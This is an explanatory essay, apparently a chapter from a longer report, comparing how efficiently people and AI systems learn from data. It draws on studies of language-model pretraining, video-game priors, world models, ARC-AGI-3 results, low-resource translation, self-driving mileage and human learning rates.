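Lower loss usually comes with better abilities. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble scored 9 percentage points higher than their best standard model, averaged over three fairly easy tests of science and common sense. But these tests leave out much of what a child can do. BabyLM entries can score almost as well as adults on grammar while barely beating chance on everyday physical knowledge. Nobody has shown that training a model on the same 100 million tokens many times enables it to learn a new game from an explanation.

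### How much past progress came from better methods

Patel and Han estimated how much better training methods have become. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design, with its training settings, and a public text collection. They then trained small models using the combinations of design and text, and compared these by how much computation each needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests.

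Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of only about 15, much less than the product of the two, 44. The newer text collections were better mainly because their makers had filtered web pages more carefully, in some cases with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

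These figures are savings in computation, and the savings in data from better designs were smaller still. When developers divide computation well between model size and data, using a quarter of the computation means using about half as many tokens. By this rough rule, six years of better designs cut the text needed by about half. This supports Patel's suspicion that AI has become much more capable without learning much more from each example.

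However, this is weak evidence that data efficiency is hard to improve, because few researchers were trying to improve it. Kim and colleagues found a larger saving in a single project once they made data the only limit. Patel and Han also warn that their largest training runs were small. Some newer designs mainly keep the training of very large models from breaking down, a benefit that would not appear in small runs. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

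The result suggests that children might also need less data than models because their data is better. But in the BabyLM research, models trained on speech to children did no better than models trained on Wikipedia, so the filtering that helps a model answer science questions probably has no close equivalent at home.

### Branwen's puzzle

Branwen points out that networks often don't do badly when data is scarce, although they should if they really learned so little from each example. He cites in-context learning in general, models that begin to translate an obscure language after reading one grammar book, and the networks trained on one child's video or a simulated chick's surroundings. In games, people also lose much of their advantage when researchers disguise the objects they would normally recognise. So he asks why pretraining needs so much data when networks compare well with people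 in narrow tests.

Part of the answer may be that a model can learn from a grammar book only after pretraining, while the networks in the chick experiments started untrained but learned a much simpler skill than conversation. Pretraining also teaches a model far more facts than any person knows, and any learner, however efficient, would need a lot of text to learn them.

Branwen's second puzzle is that GPT-3 was far smaller than a brain but didn't seem to know or do that much less than a person. It had about 175 billion parameters, less than a five-hundredth of the number of synapses in a brain. Some neuroscientists think a synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters, which would make GPT-3 less than a hundred-thousandth of the size of a brain. GPT-3 could also recite whole pages after seeing them once, while people, who have vastly more connections, forget most of their childhood.

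Branwen's explanation is that brains are oversized networks with a very high learning rate, meaning that each update moves the parameters a long way. A network can fit its training examples in many ways. Solutions that depend on exact parameter values tend to memorise the examples, while those that still work when the parameters shift a little tend to generalise better. Large updates keep throwing the network out of the first kind of solution until it lands in a broad region of the second kind, a process he calls catapulting. Such a learner would remember few details and perform badly for a long time, but would eventually understand more from less data.

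This could explain why people forget so much, and why intelligent animals have long childhoods even though large networks usually learn faster per example. Branwen proposes testing the idea by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, at learning rates that repeatedly rise and fall. He expects them to do better at arithmetic and to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. He labels his proposal "unlikely", and nobody seems to have run the test.

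Recent experiments support only part of this idea. Large networks learned more from 200 million tokens when Kim and colleagues prevented them from memorising, and Min found that noisier updates helped up to a point. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate was lower for the two larger models than for the two smaller ones. None of these models had more than 1.4 billion parameters, so models with trillions might behave differently. Children also differ from a learner that performs badly until late in training, since most can hold a simple conversation by the age of four.

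### Why a synapse is not a parameter

Any argument based on the brain's size depends on how many parameters a synapse is worth. One way to estimate this is to compare how much information each can store. Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and found about 26 distinguishable sizes. Since a synapse's size is closely related to its strength, it could store about 4.7 bits. John Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. By this measure, a synapse is worth about 1.3 parameters.

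A parameter in an ordinary network multiplies one number by another, but a synapse's effect depends on its recent activity and on which nearby synapses are active. When David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, they needed five to eight layers. Counting each synapse as one parameter could therefore underestimate the brain's effective size by a large factor.

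Other differences between brains and language models mean that counting synapses overestimates the brain's effective size. A language model uses the same parameters for every word in its prompt, much as a convolutional network reuses its weights across an image. Synapses can't share strengths in this way, so the brain needs more of them to do the same job. Much of the cortex also handles sight, touch and movement, and may contribute little to language or algebra.

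It is also unclear which of a model's parameters to count. Many of the largest models send each token through only a few of their specialised parts. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. The brain is 100 times larger than Kimi K2 if we count all the model's parameters and about 3,000 times larger if we count only those used for each token, although most of the brain's neurons are also quiet at any given moment.

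People who have lost much of their brain provide a rough check on how much size matters. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a young child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children still learn to talk. This fits the idea that the brain is oversized. In the Chinchilla formula, halving a network of 100 trillion parameters would raise its loss by only 0.002. But if half a brain is enough to learn language from a normal childhood, the other half can't greatly reduce the amount of data a child needs.

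Size isn't sufficient either. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, has 37 billion neurons in long-finned pilot whales, almost twice as many as in people. Nobody has found that these whales have anything like human language.

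## How quickly people and AI systems pick up a new task

An adult starting an unfamiliar video game already has decades of experience with objects and other people, and has usually played other games. A language model given the same game has already been trained on trillions of tokens. How much more experience such a learner needs to pick up a new skill depends heavily on how well the task fits what the learner already knows.

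### Video games without the familiar cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used a simple game in which a robot climbs towards a princess, past fire and angry pink creatures. Players received no instructions. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played the same game redrawn with unfamiliar textures, and needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement-learning program that earned rewards for curiosity needed about 4 million inputs for either version. Changing only the artwork therefore cut the ratio of the program's inputs to people's from about 1,300 to about 600.

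For their main experiment, the researchers built a larger game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door. They made several versions with the same layout and shortest route, and recruited 120 new players for each.

| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
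| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects look like something else (spikes as ice cream, for example) | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As with the hidden surfaces, but every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
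| All the visual cues masked together | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating helped players more than knowing what a key is for. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, but they could still see which places to try. Adding decoys removed that help too. With every cue masked, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route.

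These players still had useful priors. They knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that a game has a goal. Turning the screen on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, raised the average time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with no visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys. They found it extremely hard, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

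To check whether the masked games were simply harder to see, the researchers gave their program similar versions of the smaller game. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable did not significantly change how long the program took. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network treats similar patches of an image alike.

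Masking all the visual cues made people about 11 times slower. This may be an underestimate, because many players gave up even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. If people slowed by the same factor in the smaller game, they would need about 33,000 inputs, still roughly 120 times fewer than the program. So visual priors account for a large part of people's advantage in this experiment, but by this rough estimate not all of it. Priors that the masking didn't remove could explain some of the remaining gap, and so could the weakness of a 2018 program.

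Prior expectations can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2021) did the reverse experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, giving a program some of the knowledge people have. The program assumed that a game contains kinds of objects, that each kind moves in some regular way, that something may happen when two objects touch, and that certain events win or lose the game. It worked out which rules best explained what it saw, deliberately tried collisions it had not yet observed, and planned its moves using its current best guess at the rules.

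On 90 games in the style of early arcade games, it learned within minutes of play, about as efficiently as people. The standard deep-learning programs needed far more experience. The assumptions help because they leave little to learn. A game with ten kinds of object has only 45 pairs of different kinds, and one collision may be enough to learn what each pair does. A network that starts from random parameters must also learn that the game contains objects.

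The program had a big advantage, though. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them in a picture. It also described rules in much the same terms as the language in which the games were written. Its prior fitted these games almost perfectly. One commenter on Knoche's essay objected that the result has no bearing on deep learning, since the program wasn't a neural network. Another replied that if a known method can match people once it has good priors, people's speed may come mostly from their priors too. The experiment shows that a special learning algorithm isn't necessary for human speed on simple games, but it leaves open how a learner could acquire such convenient priors for the real world.

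### Practice inside a world model

A learner can also get more from its experience by using it to build a simulator. When learning a game, for example, it first plays the real game for a while and stores what happened. It then trains a network to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and a chosen action. It practises inside those predictions, trying actions it never took before, and then returns to the real game, where it plays better and continues learning.

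Suppose an AI system that can predict the results of its actions has made 100,000 real moves. If it simulates 15 moves onwards from each situation it has met, it gets 1.5 million moves of practice, and it can get more by trying different actions from the same situations. But prediction errors build up. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, a sequence of 15 steps is entirely right 86% of the time, and one of 100 steps only 37%. Such systems therefore tend to simulate short sequences and estimate the value of whatever comes afterwards.

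EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of the most data-efficient programs of this type. Before each move, it samples a few possible actions, predicts their results and concentrates its search on the promising ones. It also reviews old games with its improved model to find better moves. In a standard test on 26 Atari games, it gets 100,000 moves per game, about two hours of play. The human scores in DeepMind's original Atari comparison came from a professional games tester after roughly two hours of practice per game, so the program and the tester probably had similar amounts of experience.

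According to Knoche, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. Its average score was 2.43, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human scores 1, but a few lopsided wins inflated this number. The median was 1.29. The results for individual games varied enormously:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
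| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The system did best at games that reward quick reactions with frequent points. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who has to find clues scattered over many screens, and random moves rarely score. A world model can't help much because it can't predict rewards in places the player has never been, whereas a person sees a detective and starts looking for clues.

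People also plan in larger steps. A commenter on the essay points out that most world models predict one move at a time, whereas someone planning a trip thinks about getting to the airport and ignores each footstep. At 99% accuracy per step, a plan of ten large steps works about 90% of the time, while a plan of a thousand small steps almost never works.

World models can also learn from other players' experience. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in 2025, learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised only inside the simulation, and became the first program to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of correct decisions. Earlier attempts to learn from recordings had used about 100 times as much data. The simulator could learn most of what it needed about the effects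 of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of the player's key presses. If this carries over to the real world, a machine could learn how things generally behave from ordinary video, and need much less experience of acting itself.

Byrnes objects to counting only the real experience. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, trained on about 40 million games against itself. He imagines someone showing that only 100 of those needed a real chess simulator, and that the rest could have happened in the program's "head". He would find this interesting but would still care about the 40 million. Nobody plays millions of games in their head, so a program that has to do so learns differently from people.

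In reply, a commenter suggested that people might unconsciously run many simulations far faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. There is some evidence that animals replay experiences quickly. When a rat rests after running along a track, cells in its hippocampus often fire in the same order as during the run, perhaps 10 to 20 times as fast. But even at 20 times normal speed, eight hours of continuous replay during sleep would add only 160 hours of experience to a 16-hour day. That would multiply the day's experience by about ten, compared with a ratio of 400,000 in Byrnes's chess example.

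So Byrnes is probably right that imagined practice on this scale is a poor explanation of human learning. It can still be a good substitute for human learning, and he accepts that such methods are useful when data is scarce and computation is plentiful. For example, if a robot breaks something each time it makes a mistake, its owner will want to keep the number of real attempts low.

### ARC-AGI-3: people and AI systems in unfamiliar games

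The grid games in ARC-AGI-3 have few of the cues that Dubey and colleagues masked, such as keys or ladders. For each level a system completes, ARC Prize calculates a score $s$ from the number of actions it took, $a$, and a human baseline, $h$:

$$s = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level carries a third of the weight, so a system that never finishes it can score at most 66.7%. The total score is the average over all the games.

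The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle numbers if the count is even. At launch, The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten players. The foundation changed it because one lucky early choice could set a standard nobody else could reach. It estimated that the new baseline and a higher cap per level together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The easier baseline could matter more for systems that finish nearly every level. If the second-best player took 60 actions and the median player took 100, a system that took 100 would now score 100% for the level, up from 36%.

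A score of 100% is also much better than an average person would get. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public and gives results for 25 of the games. Everyone who tried one of these games solved it, but only 2 of 14 players solved a different one. Overall, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). They had 90 minutes for about nine games, so some may have run out of time or patience.

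AI scores rose very quickly, but in the spring GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. The replays in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* show some of the reasons for these low scores. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out the general rule. Sometimes they mistook the game for another they knew from training, much as Dubey's players assumed the princess was the goal. They could also complete a level without learning anything that helped with the next one.

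By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. Scores from September onward were far higher but depended heavily on how ARC Prize connected each model to the games. The table gives recent scores from Faisal and ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard connection | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

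The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The alternative uses the developer's own tools to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Memory seems to matter more than extra reasoning here, since Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's tools even with its reasoning setting at "none".

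Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticises news reports, including her own outlet's, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% its predecessor scored using the standard harness. That comparison exaggerates the progress between the two models. But the developer's harness is arguably fairer for a comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking when they made earlier moves.

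Older models were also better learners than their official scores suggested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had passed the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. In the human tests, 8 of 11 people solved the same game.

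Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write the game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. This is close to what Tsividis's program did, except that the language model has to work out what the objects are and can propose any rule it can write in code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13% officially. The 95% is somewhat inflated because when the model did badly on a game, Zeng and colleagues replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

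A much smaller system can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard from an open model running on a single chip without internet access. The system tests its guesses with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. Its weights don't change while it learns a game, so models can do what these games require with in-context learning and good notes.

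At its highest reasoning setting and with OpenAI's tools, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in the number of actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Models now tend either to misunderstand a game altogether or to play it with about as few actions as people.

However, the human players had little reason to save actions. ARC Prize paid them a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they solved, so it made sense to press buttons quickly and see what happened. They might have used far fewer actions if they had to pay for each one. A model can think for thousands of words before each move without lowering its score. Developers could also train models on large numbers of similar games, which would count as extra experience under Chollet's definition. ARC Prize also points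 out that, unlike most of life, its games have fixed rules and definite goals.

Even with these reservations, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained model always needs far more data than a person to learn something new. They are weaker evidence about skills that take months to learn, such as Patel's example of video editing.

### Learning a language from one book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested how well language models and one person, Tanzer himself, could learn to translate it from the same material: a grammar book of several hundred pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences.

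Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a correct one. Tanzer scored 51.6 when translating into English and 57.0 when translating into Kalamang. The best model scores were 44.7 and 45.8. The models of the time could fit only parts of the book in their prompts. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in all of the material, translated into Kalamang about as well as Tanzer.

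A comparison with one volunteer is weak evidence that the model matches human data efficiency, and he and the model may have learned different things from the book. Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations of grammar from its translated example sentences in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. A small conventional translation model, trained further on the same translated sentences, did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

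So the models were mostly matching words and phrases with examples, not applying rules as a student does who reads that the verb comes last and then puts it there. Explanations of grammar did help when the models had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical or label its parts. Aycock and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with human learners, who might also rely mainly on the examples.

The result also limits what we can conclude about explanations in general, because a sentence stating a rule can replace hundreds of examples only for a learner who knows how to apply it. The models in these tests are more than two years old, though, and current ones may be much better at following a written rule.

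Jacques Pesnot Lerousseau and Christopher Summerfield (2025) compared people and transformers more closely in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. They trained 530 people and a set of small networks on the same task, answering a query about a sequence. A learner could succeed by remembering particular examples or by working out the rule from the current sequence, but only the second approach works for examples the learner hasn't seen before.

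People and transformers both tended to memorise examples when a few were repeated often, and to learn to use the rule when the examples were varied. With a balanced mixture, they could do both. This similarity in what kind of data leads them to generalise supports Amodei's expectation that training on a wide range of tasks will help models learn new ones.

People did better when the varied examples came early, but the networks did not. This fits the results of the BabyLM contest, in which ordering text from easy to hard rarely helped. Good teaching may therefore save people more data than it saves networks. However, the experiment compared the effects of different training data and did not measure how many examples each kind of learner needs.

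### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of the data gap. A teenager practises for 20 to 50 hours, or 600 to 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Knoche reports that Waymo's robotaxis have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, at least 130,000 times as far as the teenager. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system.

These totals greatly overstate how much driving a machine needs to learn. Waymo's cars drove most of those miles while carrying passengers, after they could already drive. A company also needs a huge number of miles to show that its cars are safe. If fatal accidents happen at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, the company would have to drive far enough for this chance to fall to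 5%:

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A teenager, by contrast, gets a licence after one short test because the examiner can take a lot for granted. Someone who can park and obey traffic lights presumably also knows that a child may run after a ball.

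New drivers and self-driving cars also reach different standards of performance. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have almost three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Waymo reported in 2025 that in 127 million miles of driving, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Nobody knows how many miles of training a machine would need just to match a new teenage driver.

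The teenager's earlier experience probably explains much of the rest. As Byrnes points out, nobody can yet give a learning program the equivalent of a childhood before it learns to drive, but developers have made some progress toward this. Waymo now trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles, using a world model based on Google's Genie 3, and Tesla trains its software in a simulator learned from its cars' videos. These companies already have world models, so the lack of one can't explain why they use so much data, though a richer one might still help.

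Knoche puts more weight on the computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has nearly 5,000 times that many synapses. Sharing parameters across the camera image probably narrows this difference only a little, because just a few per cent of the brain's synapses do early visual processing.

A network's small size could easily make it drive worse than a person, but it is a weaker explanation for why the network needs so many miles of training. A company could train a large network in a data centre, where memory is plentiful, and then train the small one to imitate it, much as Kim and colleagues trained one model to imitate an ensemble. If size were the main reason networks need so much driving, the large network should be able to learn from a few thousand miles, and no company has shown one that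 can.

Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That version would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current computer. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, at least 350 times as long as a teenager's lessons. But a 16-year-old has been awake for more than 80,000 hours, so the program would still have less than a quarter of the teenager's experience of the world.

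## Whether human learning is near a ceiling

People are not at the ceiling of learning efficiency in every task. EfficientZero V2 beats people at some Atari games after a similar amount of play. A program that learned to drive with less than a quarter of a teenager's experience would show that people are below the ceiling in driving too, but nobody has built one. How far below the ceiling people are depends on how we define it.

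If a card game has 1,024 possible rules and each hand ends in a win or a loss, a player can't count on one result to eliminate more than half of the remaining rules. No strategy therefore guarantees finding the right rule in fewer than 10 hands. We can call this the information limit, the least data that could determine the answer, however clever the learner is.

Priors change how much data a learner needs, as they did for Ana and Ben. A player who grew up with similar games might need only two or three hands. People might make the best possible use of their data given their priors and still learn more slowly than someone with better priors.

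Computation also limits learning. If it takes an hour to check one rule against the record of play, checking all 1,024 takes more than four months of eight-hour days. Even if the first ten hands contain the answer, a player who has to decide tonight can't work it out in time. The feasible limit is the best any learner could do with an amount of computation it could actually have, whereas the ideal learner is assumed to have unlimited computation.

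### The fewest words a child could need

To estimate the information limit for language, we need to know how much there is to learn. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, put the average English-speaking adult's knowledge of the language at 12.5 million bits. For each part of the language, they compared how uncertain a learner would be before and after learning it:

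| What the adult knows | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds at 15 bits | 750 |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits | 400,000 |
| Meanings | 40,000 at 300 bits | 12 million |
| How common each word is | 40,000 at 2 bits | 80,000 |
| Grammar | Ways to group the words in 111 textbook sentences | 697 |

Word meanings make up most of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions. Someone who learns "accordion" narrows down its position by about 1 bit in each dimension, even if they are unsure whether the word covers a concertina. For grammar, they counted the possible ways to group the words in a sentence. A three-word sentence has two, so knowing the right one gives 1 bit of information. An 11-word sentence has 16,796, so knowing the right one gives 14 bits. This count leaves out a lot of grammar,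 such as the rule about who "herself" can refer to.

An adult knows 12.5 million bits of information about their language. If every word a child heard supplied 10 new bits, 1.25 million words would be enough to learn it all. An average American toddler hears that many in just over two months, and children in talkative families hear 30 to 40 million by age three. But a three-year-old knows less than an adult. If a three-year-old knows 1,000 words, at about 310 bits each, 31,000 words of speech would be enough to learn them, and the average child has heard over 600 times as many. An adult who has heard and read 200 million words has taken in 160 times the 1.25 million needed.

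The estimate is very rough. Mollica and Piantadosi give a range of 0.8 to 40.8 million bits, which would put the adult minimum anywhere from 80,000 to 4 million words. They also leave out several kinds of knowledge, such as how people take turns in conversation and which words tend to occur together.

No real learner could get 10 new bits from every word, because speakers repeat themselves. About one English word in 20 is "the", so a child who hears 1.25 million words hears "the" some 60,000 times. A word as rare as "ibex", at one in a million, has a 29% chance of never coming up. If it comes up once, the child would have to learn all 300 bits of its meaning from that one use. Words also become more predictable as a child learns the language, so each one carries less information. Much of the remaining information is about what the speaker is reporting rather than about English, as when "We're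 having soup" tells a four-year-old what is for lunch.

In another respect, 1.25 million words is too high for a minimum, because much of the information does not arrive in words. A child who has watched someone play an accordion already knows most of what the word "accordion" means and only has to learn which thing it names. Mollica and Piantadosi calculate that if children had all 40,000 concepts in advance, matching them to words would take only about 554,000 bits. Teaching such a child one word would supply about 15 bits. The 11 million or so bits beyond the 554,000 could come from looking and touching. Knoche's estimate implies that the optic nerves carry 12.5 million bits in about a second, though few of those bits are relevant to any particular word.

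The grammar figure is the clearest sign that something other than a lack of information holds learners back. At 10 bits a word, 70 words would supply the 697 bits needed. Yet the transformers that Yang and colleagues trained on 100 million words did barely better than chance on one kind of question. A learner has to find the right combination of groupings among $2^{697}$ possibilities (a 210-digit number), far too many for any computer to check one by one. The learner therefore needs either a bias towards the right answer or a clever way of searching.

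Mollica and Piantadosi find human learning remarkable because storing 12.5 million bits in 18 years means remembering about 1,900 bits of language a day. Zheng and Meister estimate that people think and act at 10 bits a second, and at that rate 1,900 bits take about three minutes. The daily total alone is therefore weak evidence that people are near a limit, though they may well have very sophisticated ways of learning a language.

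### Judgements close to the ideal

There is better evidence that people sometimes make nearly the best possible use of what they already know. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) gave 350 students a single number and asked them to predict another. For example, they asked how much a film would take in total if it had taken $40 million so far, and how long a poem was if a friend quoted line 5 of it.

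They compared the answers with a Bayesian calculation. Let $t$ be the number the student sees and $T$ the total. If the student is equally likely to come across the film or poem at any point, the probability of each possible total is:

$$p(T \mid t) \propto \frac{1}{T}\, p(T), \qquad T \geq t$$

The prior $p(T)$ is the actual distribution of totals, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum took from public records. The best guess is the median of the posterior distribution, so the true total is equally likely to be above or below it.

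Different priors lead to very different prediction rules. Most films make little money and a few make a fortune. For that kind of distribution, the best guess of the final total is a constant multiple of the amount so far, about 1.5 for films, so a film that has taken $40 million should end up with about $60 million. Human lifespans cluster around 75 years, so the best guess for an 18-year-old man is about 75, and for a man of 96 it is only slightly more than 96.

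The students' median answers followed the right rule each time. They were indistinguishable from the best possible predictions for film takings, film running times, poem lengths, lifespans and terms in the US House of Representatives, and close to them for cake baking times, which follow no simple pattern.

When predicting the reigns of pharaohs, the students used the right kind of rule, adding a fixed number of years to the reign so far, but they added too many. A second group of students put a typical reign at 30 years, when the true figure is about 16. Someone who believes the higher figure should add about 12 years, rather than the correct 6 or 7. Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that the first group's answers closely fitted this mistaken belief. People can therefore be near the best performance their priors allow but some way below what better priors would allow.

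However, the median of people's guesses can be accurate even when most of the individual guesses are not. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* (Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, 2008) showed that the results would look much the same if each student remembered only two examples, say two films and their takings, and used a crude rule of thumb. Some students would guess far too high and others far too low, and the errors would mostly cancel. The spread of the students' answers fitted this explanation better than the idea that each student knew the whole distribution.

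Even if every student had been right, the experiment measures how well people use a prior, not how efficiently they acquire one. The students had spent about 20 years hearing about films, ages and cakes. An ideal learner might have worked out the same distributions from a few dozen examples of each, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the students needed dozens or thousands.

### Students who improve at the same rate

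If people learn as fast as anyone could, they should all learn at about the same speed, and in some settings they seem to. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from primary school to university, in subjects such as mathematics, science and languages. The students first read or heard an explanation, then practised on a computer that corrected their mistakes.

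Students needed seven attempts on average to master each small skill. The researchers counted a skill as mastered when a student had an 80% chance of getting the next question right. Strong students needed about four attempts and weaker ones more than 13, mostly because the strong students started out knowing more. Both groups improved by about 2.5 percentage points per attempt.

Others have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, report strong support for it in data from over 15,000 students. In a study of chemistry students, *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025), the middle half of students initially got between 54% and 69% of answers right, but their learning curves were nearly parallel.

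The maths teacher Justin Skycak disputes that students' learning rates are so similar. In *Critique of Paper*, he points out that a student at the 75th percentile of Koedinger and colleagues' ranking learns 1.5 times as fast per attempt as one at the 25th. The ratio is 2 if we measure progress in log-odds, which account for the last few percentage points being the hardest to gain.

He also objects that the method ignores what students learn from the lesson itself. A student who gets 75% of questions right straight after the lesson might reach 80% after three or four attempts, while another starts at 55% and needs 13 attempts to reach 80%. In log-odds, both improve by about 0.08 or 0.09 per attempt, so the method counts them as equally fast. But if they knew the same amount before the lesson, the first student learned faster. Skycak once tutored a boy who got top marks in an advanced calculus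 exam after about 400 practice problems. The pupils in his accelerated class did about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6 out of 5. This is only an anecdote, but if some people need a tenth of the usual practice, most people can't be at the limit.

Even if everyone learned at exactly the same rate, that would not show that people learn as well as possible. Training the same network twice with the same settings but different random starting values usually produces almost identical learning curves, yet Kim and colleagues cut the data such networks need about fivefold by training them differently. People may learn at similar rates because they have the same kind of brain, whether or not that kind of brain learns well. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) reports four experiments on another kind of learning, in which everyone picked up a hidden sequence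 of movements through practice and nobody was consistently better at it than anyone else. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, that connections between neurons change at much the same rate in everyone.

The seven attempts are evidence that people are far from the information limit. Students practise after a teacher or a textbook has explained what to do. Someone who has just read how to solve $2x + 3 = 11$ has all the information needed to solve every equation of that form, and a computer program with the same instructions would need no practice. Some of the attempts may help students discover what the explanation left out. The rest help them remember the method and carry it out reliably.

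### What people fail to take in

The most direct argument that human learning is below the ceiling is that people lose much of what reaches their senses. Speakers produce five or six syllables a second. According to *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, the memory of a sound lasts less than a tenth of a second, and people can hold only four to seven unrelated words in order. A child who doesn't make sense of a sentence at once usually loses it. If the end of a story explains a puzzling remark at the beginning, the child may no longer remember the remark, whereas a language model can still access every word in its prompt.

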